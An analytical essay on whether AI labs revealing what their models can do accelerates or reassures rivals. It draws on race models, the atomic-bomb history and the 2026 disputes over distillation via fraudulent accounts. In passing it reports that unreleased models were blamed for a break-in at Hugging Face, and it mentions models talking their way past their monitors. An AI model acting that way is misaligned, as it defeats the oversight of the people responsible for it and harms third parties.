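# Whether disclosing a leading AI project's capabilities accelerates rivals or reassures them

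## What a leading AI project can reveal, and to whom

Capability disclosure means letting others learn what an AI system can do, as distinct from how its developers built it. This is mostly a concern for the few organisations that train the most powerful systems, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies test their models and often use them in their own research before any customer sees them, and they never release some models at all. The companies therefore have to decide what to tell people about systems that nobody outside can try.

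Some people who think about AI competition expect disclosure to spur rivals, because news of a strong result shows them that a goal is reachable, and so worth racing for or stealing. Others think silence is more dangerous, because rivals who don't know what the leader can do may become frightened and race harder, or even resort to sabotage or attack. Both predictions are plausible, and which one fits depends a good deal on what the project reveals, who hears it and how.

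### Kinds of information

A project can reveal that it exists, which a classified government programme might not do. It can reveal what its systems can do, for example their test scores, a problem they have solved or their ability to find flaws in software. It can separately reveal how the systems work, including their algorithms, source code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). It can also disclose how much computing power it has and what it uses it for, what safety measures it takes, and what it intends to do with its systems.

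In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that these kinds of openness have different strategic effects and should be judged separately. He worried most about openness in science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. A leader with close rivals cannot easily stop. Bostrom gave the examples of a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works, and another that makes the system run a hundred times slower. A project with a long lead could adopt either, but in a tight race doing so would let a less careful competitor take the lead, and a large enough pool of competitors probably contains one.

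Bostrom was less sure about capabilities. His abstract lists them, with a "possibly", among the things whose disclosure could tighten the race, and he later calls the effect mixed. Outsiders who know what AI can do are able to plan, forecast the risks and fund safety work when it is most needed. Yet a footnote points to a simple race model in which openness about capabilities makes things worse even when it doesn't help rivals with design. The harm in that model comes only from incentives, because competitors act differently when they know where they stand. Bostrom also noted that a government that can see what a project has achieved knows when and where to take it over, whereas publishing the code leaves less to seize.

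He had few doubts about the rest. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good as long as it did not lead to sharing other things. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, since competitors who expect to gain something from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

These verdicts date from a time when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI work at conferences, and Bostrom used "openness" as shorthand for publishing code and ideas as promptly as possible. The leading companies have since become more guarded. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without publishing any.

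The kinds are also hard to keep apart. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what share of their inference (the computing spent on running models, as opposed to training them) goes to models in internal use. That figure contains no design secrets, but a competitor who sees it jump may conclude that the company has begun to automate its own research, and hurry to do the same. The paper recommends that companies publish rounded summaries and give the sensitive numbers to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues think the added pressure to race is small with those precautions.

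Safety information overlaps with capability information too. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states publish their alignment methods, the techniques that keep an AI system doing what its developers intend, while keeping capabilities to themselves. The essay acknowledges that some methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, improve both alignment and capabilities. It lists red-teaming results, the findings of testers who attack a system on purpose, as mostly safe to share. That seems too broad, because a finding that a model can talk its way past its monitors or break into a server also reveals a capability.

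### Audiences

Rival firms can respond to a disclosure by hiring, buying chips or copying an approach. Rival states can do the same, and can also spy, sabotage or threaten. The project's own government can regulate it, fund it or take it over. Inspectors can check whether a claim is true. The public can demand rules and prepare for what is coming. For that reason, Peter Wildeford, quoted by Transformer, argued that companies should disclose a capability close to the time they notice it rather than when they launch a product.

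Some channels reach only one of these audiences. As Charnock and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act sets up a similar confidential report. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to describe how they have used each model, including in developing other models. Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so blurry that a working internal system could escape these duties altogether.

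The one serious trial of inspection took place in February and March 2026, when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company received a private report and approved what non-public information METR could use. A company could redact facts about itself, or drop out at any point before that approval without anyone being told. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities. This arrangement let the inspectors learn a lot about each company's best models while the companies learned little from the public report about who was ahead.

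Bostrom expected some projects to aim their disclosures at chosen listeners in this way. A public document cannot be aimed like that. On Friday, 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that acknowledged a stronger, unreleased model. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, was online with the test scores at 7:22 the next morning in Beijing, still Friday evening in New York. Its headline compares the model to a privately hoarded nuclear weapon.

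### Routes

That report was an announcement, so its audience had to take the project's word for it. A demonstration requires less trust. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Anyone with enough mathematical training can check the proof, whether or not they trust Anthropic.

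Releasing a product reveals still more, because a rival can buy access and run its own tests. But a released product may not show everything its underlying model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

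The project does not control the remaining ways its capabilities can become known. Employees talk to outsiders, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also named insiders leaking milestones, and a culture of boasting, among the forces that push capabilities into the open. Accidents can reveal capabilities too. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, to unreleased models. Rivals also spy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that industrial espionage happens all the time and that the United States and China constantly hack each other.

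A project that keeps quiet usually still leaves its rivals with rumours, stolen fragments and guesswork, and Bostrom remarked that attempting secrecy sometimes draws more attention to what is hidden. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what rivals already know or would soon learn anyway. If a rival's spies will have the test scores within a month, publishing them today speeds that rival up by a month at most. If the rival has only rumours, publication may greatly raise or lower its estimate of the project's capabilities, because rumours are easy to dismiss as hype or to exaggerate.

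### The gap in December 2026

The leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they release, and they publish some figures about the unreleased ones. Mills reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that people inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models. The published figures are older and less dramatic. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system called Model 2. On a composite index of general ability, Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz equates that difference with about a month of progress (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap was wider on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, while the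 company's human researchers score 85%, according to 新智元. An outsider could fairly describe Model 2 as slightly ahead or well ahead, depending on the test. The report also stopped at 15 July, so it doesn't show how large the gap was by November.

Companies have several reasons to hold a model back. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased model might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous, or that Anthropic might fear speeding up its competitors. One researcher in the interview study mentioned distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. A company is less exposed to distillation if it never sells access to its best model. Of the 20 participants in that study who gave a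 clear view, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

The gap between internal and public models matters to rivals because the internal models help build the next generation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal use as "upstream" of everything the public later sees. A competitor that judges the leader by its products therefore sees an earlier stage of the leader's progress and, if it knows this, has to guess at the current stage.

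### The two arguments as premises

The argument that disclosure accelerates rivals needs three things to be true:

1. Some rival doubts that the goal can be reached, or misjudges how far ahead or behind it stands.
2. The disclosure changes that belief in a way that makes extra effort look worthwhile.
3. The rival is able to add effort, whether money, chips, staff or theft, and does so.

The first premise fails for a rival that is already convinced and well informed, and the third for one that is already working as fast as it can. The second conflates feasibility signals, which are evidence that a goal once thought doubtful can be reached, with position signals, which are evidence of how far ahead or behind a competitor is. Position signals do not always spur a rival on. A laggard who learns that the leader is close may push harder, while one who learns that the leader is far ahead may give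 up or turn to stealing. Researchers use formal race models, discussed later, to try to determine when each response makes sense.

The argument that disclosure reassures has premises of its own:

1. Left to guess, rivals fear something worse than the truth.
2. They believe what the project discloses.
3. The truth is less alarming than the fear, by enough to change what they do.

Rivals are harder to convince here than in the first argument. A project can show them that something is possible by doing it once where they can see. To reassure them, it has to show that it has nothing worse in reserve, which no demonstration can do. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate what its internal models can do if no outsider is able to check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published claims form a record that regulators can later use against the company. That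 may reassure a regulator in California, but a foreign government has no such recourse. Honesty is not enough either. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it did not need to suspect the company of lying to say so. By August, Anthropic itself was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

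Whether the third premise holds depends on what the project has to disclose at the time. The August figures might have reassured a rival that had imagined a great leap. But if the November models are as powerful and as hard to control as the people who spoke to Mills believe, a full and credible account of them could frighten rivals more than the rumours did.

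## Learning that something can be done

Evidence that a project is feasible can speed up a rival by making the project look worth its cost. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 250 if it succeeds. A rival needs a 40% chance of success to break even, so one that puts the chance at 30% doesn't start. If the leader then shows that the project can succeed, the rival's estimate rises to nearly 100% and it goes ahead. A rival that had already put the chance at 90% would have started anyway, so the disclosure changes little for it.

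The effect of learning that something can be done depends on how much the rival doubted that particular goal. The leading AI companies already believe that AI is worth building, but any of them might still doubt that a system could run a whole research programme without people. The effect also depends on the payoff. If the leader's success means that the rival can only come second, and second place pays 90 on a project that costs 100, the rival would lose 10 even though it now knows that the project would work.

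A signal can also keep a rival from wasting effort on methods that don't work. Suppose there are two methods, each taking 100 units of effort to try, and only one works. A rival that has to guess spends 150 units on average, while one that knows which method worked spends 100. To save this effort, the rival needs some hint about which method worked, not just the news that someone has reached the goal.

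The signal may matter most inside the rival's organisation, where scientists often believe in a project before its funders do. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, V. A. Maslov and V. S. Shpinel', asked the defence ministry's inventions office to register their idea for a uranium bomb. The referees doubted that such a bomb could explode, and the office refused in 1941. In December 1946 it reversed the decision and issued the certificates. In *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev*, Shpinel' (2002) attributed the reversal to the American bomb, which he said had removed the doubts. He was defending his own invention, and the two historians he was correcting thought the office had probably just wanted to honour the first Soviet bomb design. But their explanation does not account for the 1941 refusal. Issuing certificates also costs little, so the episode is better evidence of a change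 in belief than of a change in spending.

### When a competitor gains by revealing

Economists have studied a version of this question in which firms race to finish a research project and must decide whether to tell each other about a partial success. In some earlier models, a firm automatically learned of its rival's success and always benefited from the news, because it showed that the problem could be solved. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) lets firms keep their successes secret and reaches a different conclusion.

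In their model, two firms work on a project with two stages. The first stage may be impossible, and each firm pays for every day it works on that stage. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and collect a reward, after which both firms can work on the second stage. Or it can keep quiet and start the second stage alone, at the risk that the other firm also solves the first stage and takes half the credit.

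Firms in this model disclose early successes, hide later ones and give up if they have had no success by a certain date. Early in the race, the other firm will keep trying for a long time and may well find the solution itself, so it makes sense for the successful firm to disclose and take the reward while it is available. Later, the other firm is close to concluding that the first stage is impossible. Disclosure would show it otherwise, while silence will probably lead it to quit.

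In Song and Zhao's numerical example, each firm starts out 80% sure that the first stage can be solved. If it can, a firm needs one unit of time on average to solve it. A firm discloses a success that comes before time 0.103, hides one that comes between 0.103 and 0.294, and quits at 0.294 if it has not succeeded. When research costs a quarter as much, firms disclose until 1.346 and quit at 1.537. The period in which firms hide a success lasts about 0.19 in both cases, so cheaper research lengthens only the period in which they disclose one.

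Secrecy also discourages firms in this model when research is expensive. Each firm worries that the other has already solved the first stage and is hiding it, so both quit early. In the expensive version of the example, the two firms together put in 0.588 units of fruitless work before giving up, while a firm with no competitor would put in 0.693.

Disclosure in this model means handing over the solution in return for something like a patent. An AI company that publishes a test score doesn't hand over its solution or get that kind of protection, although it may attract customers and investors. The model's motive for secrecy applies better to AI, since a rival about to abandon an approach might continue just because it heard that the approach had worked for someone else.

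*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) takes the viewpoint of a contest organiser who wants the contestants to work hard. When one contestant passes the first stage, the news is both a feasibility signal, showing that the stage is possible (the "encouragement effect"), and a position signal, showing the other contestant that it is behind (the "competition effect").

Which effect is stronger depends partly on the size of the prize. Suppose the first stage takes one year on average, the second takes two, and research costs 1 a year. Without discounting, the paper's formulas imply that the leader continues if the final prize is at least 2, while the laggard continues only if it is at least 4. With a prize of 3, the laggard gives up even though the leader's success has shown that the goal is reachable.

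The organiser also has to decide when to announce a success. If it announces every success immediately, contestants who hear nothing know that nobody has succeeded, and they lose heart faster than if it announces nothing until the end. For the same expected budget, silence makes the project more likely to be finished, but it takes longer when it is. Bimpikis and colleagues found that the organiser can do better than under either policy by saying nothing until a set date and revealing all progress from then on. To show that this beats complete silence, they had to assume a very long second stage and strong initial doubt about the first. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) found that hiding successes does not help when the winner takes the whole prize, but can help if the organiser also changes how contestants share the prize.

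A leader that wants its rivals to slow down has the opposite aim to the organiser. It gains by revealing a success when rivals already believe the goal is achievable and the news would mainly show them how far behind they are, and by concealing one when they have nearly stopped believing it. Song and Zhao cite older work in which firms disclose results to look strong and committed, to scare off competitors who dislike risk, or to put an idea on record so that nobody else can patent it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also note in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a study of races between states, that a competitor may drop out when it learns it is far behind.

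A firm can drop out of a research race more easily than a state can, however. The firm loses what it has spent and the chance of a prize, while a state that lets an enemy build a new weapon alone may lose its independence. The atomic bomb is therefore a hard case for the idea that bad news about one's position discourages effort, and a good case for testing the feasibility signal.

### The physicists' silence

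In January 1939 physicists in America learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the question before Germany took an interest.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Leo Szilard's 1939 attempt to persuade physicists to withhold their fission results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!" But by late March the Columbia group had asked a journal to hold back its papers showing that fission releases neutrons, and prominent British physicists soon promised to support the plan. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had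 already published the same finding, refused in April to hold back its next paper. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, thought German and Soviet scientists surely knew the importance of chain reactions already, and feared that it would struggle to fund its work on nuclear power if others published first.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is one of the clearest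 historical examples of rivals acting on evidence that something could be done, because nobody had built anything and the paper described no weapon, yet scientists immediately used it to ask their governments for support.

American physicists did manage to censor themselves a year later, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones. By then Fermi had agreed, angrily, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The withheld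 result would have corrected the Germans' mistake, but it concerned how to build a reactor, so it supports secrecy about methods more than secrecy about capabilities.

The silence also alerted a rival. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in an air reconnaissance squadron, still followed uranium research and noticed that foreign journals no longer printed any. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries had made the work secret and were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he sent a series of warnings to scientists and officials, including the physicist Igor Kurchatov and Stalin himself. Flerov could see the change because physicists had published so regularly on fission. If they had kept quiet from the start, as Szilard wanted, there would have been no change to see. Even so, the gap in the journals suggested only that foreign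 governments thought a bomb worth pursuing. None of them could yet be certain that one would work.

The letters' effect is hard to judge because Moscow had better evidence. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explained that in October 1941 spies delivered a British report which concluded that a bomb was possible. The Soviet government did not act on it. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin signed a State Committee of Defence decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which required the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway connects that decree with intelligence about German work. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*,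 a short article for Flerov's birthday, dates his recall from the front to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that Western projects existed. The letters probably added some support to the case that spies had already made.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Kurchatov, whom Stalin put in charge of the new project, first saw the stolen British report in late 1942 and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a RAND Corporation study that also concluded Moscow was convinced, long before the first American test in July 1945, that atomic weapons were worth trying to build. Kurchatov was therefore like the rival who already puts the chance at 90%, so the news that a bomb had worked should have changed little.

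Yet the programme grew enormously after the news. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov had asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August Stalin signed the Soviet State Defense Committee's edict (1945) creating a Special Committee under Beria, with a new directorate to run the laboratories and factories. The edict gave the directorate its own line in the state budget and forbade outsiders to interfere in its work or ask about it. The following January Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the programme in some way, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

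Between the bombing and the edict, the Americans also published an official account of how they had made the bomb, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) gives the date as 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project and released the account, kept technical details out of it. He let it describe in broad terms which ways of producing bomb material had worked, since he thought people would soon learn that from the newspapers anyway. Some critics replied that the broad picture was the valuable part, because anyone who started with the right method would work out the details.

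Soviet specialists read the book closely. After the first printing, someone on the American side removed a sentence disclosing that an unexpected build-up of fission products had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. The published Russian translation included that sentence, although it otherwise followed the later edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that the Soviets had compared the editions. The deletion may have drawn their attention to the problem.

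But the Smyth Report can hardly explain the edict. It came out only eight days earlier, in English, and Stalin's project was already collecting secret information. The edict also ordered Beria to organise more spying on atomic bombs and the uranium industry, so Soviet leaders clearly did not think they knew enough. The report also did not save the Soviet programme much exploration. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union pursued every path to a bomb, as the United States had done. Because the Americans had succeeded in more than one way, their success ruled out few of these paths.

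The explosions were more useful for choosing a design. In 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers' resolution *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* set out work on two bombs, which were to be counterparts of the plutonium bomb the Americans had tested in New Mexico and the uranium bomb they had dropped on Hiroshima. Spies could describe a design, but a successful explosion was much better evidence that it worked.

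The programme's sudden growth still needs explaining. One possibility is that the two or three men who controlled the money had not shared Kurchatov's confidence. Beria had suspected that the reports from London were planted, but the destruction of a city could not be faked. In that case, Hiroshima was a feasibility signal to these men after all, though an unintended one. The other possibility is that Hiroshima changed their view of a bomb's value more than their view of the odds of building one. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway argues that the bombing alerted Stalin to the weapon's strategic importance. In the worked example, a rival that still puts its chance of success at 30% but now values success at 400 instead of 250 expects 120, and starts without learning anything new about feasibility.

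The second explanation seems stronger for Stalin. He had funded atomic research since 1942, so he did not think a bomb was impossible, and the orders he gave after Hiroshima all concerned speed. The end of the war in Europe may be part of the explanation, because it freed people and factories only three months before the edict, but it cannot be all of it, since the request of May 1945 was so small.

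Germany was a rival with real doubts that a bomb could be built. Its government had in effect decided during the war not to build one. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he would need, and Heisenberg named a very small sum. Heisenberg and other German scientists were in British captivity when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima at six o'clock. He thought some dilettante had been fooling people, and only the nine o'clock bulletin convinced the group. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg had failed to see how little uranium a bomb needs or had never much wanted to work it out. If he had failed to see it, proof in 1942 that a bomb was possible might have accelerated Germany's work far more than the proof from Hiroshima accelerated the Soviet Union's.

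The hydrogen bomb also helps somewhat to separate urgency from information. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that President Truman's 1950 decision to develop the weapon made the Soviet effort more urgent, as did the American tests of November 1952 and March 1954. The Americans had no working design when Truman made his decision, so it did not prove that the weapon was feasible. The 1952 test proved that it was, but Soviet designers learned nothing of technical interest from the test and kept working until early 1954 on an approach the Americans had already found to be a dead end.

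## Theft and copying

A rival can try to steal or copy the leader's work instead of repeating it. Disclosure may help by revealing that the leader has something worth stealing, which is the main effect of a published test score. It can also show a thief where to look by hinting at the method or team behind a result. If the leader releases a product, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its answers. They need access to the product to do this, but the leader doesn't have to announce anything about its capabilities.

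### What a claim is worth to a thief

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, listed what a thief might want from an AI company: its models, algorithmic secrets, training data and chip designs. Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, ranked the models' weights highest. A thief would probably have to move several terabytes to copy a leading model's weights, whereas an algorithmic secret can be as short as one sentence in an internal document.

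Toner also listed what companies ought to disclose, starting with the results of capability tests, and observed that the two lists barely overlap.

A test score might still persuade a rival to try stealing whatever produced it, especially if spies had overlooked the project, as they might a small company or a classified programme. Thieves already target the leading companies and their suppliers. Toner described a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker took details of how the company develops its technology, and the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, who copied confidential files about Google's AI chips while working there. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

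A hint about method is potentially more useful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, a Google system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' private techniques can change the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. That is the extreme case, and a rival with good methods of its own would gain far less from stealing someone else's.

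### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A developer can also use the stronger model to clean training data or to grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training, so many American companies hide it.

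Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier does not need access to them. But distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. Toner described it as a way to speed up or skip some stages of training, so the copier still has to do the rest.

### The dispute of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the three had evaded this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many run by resellers, and had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger figures for some of them.

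| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
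| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Only Anthropic can see this traffic, so outsiders cannot check the counts. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their own models, so Anthropic probably did not invent the problem.

When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had announced but not released to the general public. This suggests that announcing a model without releasing it publicly prevents distillation, though Anthropic's records would not show a theft of weights that it had failed to notice.

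Announcing a model may still give copiers a target. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Anthropic complained in a June letter that distillation was helping China approach the abilities of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic was right, copiers were using training data from the models it sold to pursue the abilities of one it had withheld.

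The quarrel soon involved both governments. On 17 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which seemed to be catching up with the best American models. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, then suggested sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. Later that summer, Chinese officials were drafting possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies.

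On 8 September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called such accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Associated Press, 2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Commerce Ministry defended distillation itself as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

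The ministry had a point about the technique, though Anthropic's complaint was about fake accounts and broken terms of use. American companies also build on Chinese work. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a leading product on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot publishes its models for others to build on.

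According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for distillation.

### How much copying helps

Nobody has directly measured the benefit of copying. CNAS says a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparisons of finished models are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on science and software tests than on abstract puzzles, as they would if they had been distilled, but their developers may have put more effort into commercially useful skills. CNAS infers the benefit partly from the companies' behaviour, since competitive firms would be unlikely to invest so much in copying if it didn't help them.

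The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, but he thought DeepSeek's share was negligible. Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly makes the weaker model worse. The best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and developers have to supply the computing power for that themselves.

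Lambert based his verdict on the February figures. Alibaba's reported total is more than nine times the combined total of the three original companies, and if its exchanges were of similar length, they contained between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba may therefore have gained more than Lambert expected any company to gain. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and argues that China's progress depends heavily on American models, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

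Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, guessed, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a wide range of abilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less. The reduction varies greatly with the skill and the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. When DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

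In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation makes a company's computing three times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to a little over threefold. That would help a lagging company a lot, but it would not fully make up for having less computing power.

The American government's statements on distillation differ. A White House memorandum in April concluded that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Yet the September advisory treated distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported. A student model can outdo its teacher, so Bessent went too far when he argued that a country that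 distils American models can "never get ahead". Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, in good part because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it.

Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. If copiers needed Claude's answers to keep up, that lag should now grow, unless they switch to another company's models. Zhipu has already switched targets once, when it gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's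 product, both of which it thought were less well protected.

### Whether spies make secrecy pointless

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can either way. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, whether or not the companies tell the American public. On this view, secrecy about capabilities does little to slow a rival state. It mainly keeps citizens and legislators from learning about a danger in time to act, and leaves the few people inside the project to judge whether their system is safe.

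Toner argued that the risk of disclosing something should be compared with the existing risk of theft, not with perfect secrecy, because a company's secrets already sit on computers that spies may be able to reach.

This argument is weaker for rivals that are not states. A competing American company hears rumours and hires people from the leader, but it has no intelligence service, and neither do most developers of open models. The distillation campaigns suggest that even companies in a state with good spies may not get everything the spies could take. With a current copy of Claude's weights, Alibaba would have had little reason to send Claude 151 million prompts through fake accounts. Such companies could therefore learn something new from an announcement even if the Chinese government already knew it.

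Kokotajlo, too, has proposed that companies go beyond announcements and publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees talk about how they use unreleased models, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. Employees' accounts could point rivals to a promising method, and the researchers' access could let rivals distil models they cannot currently use.

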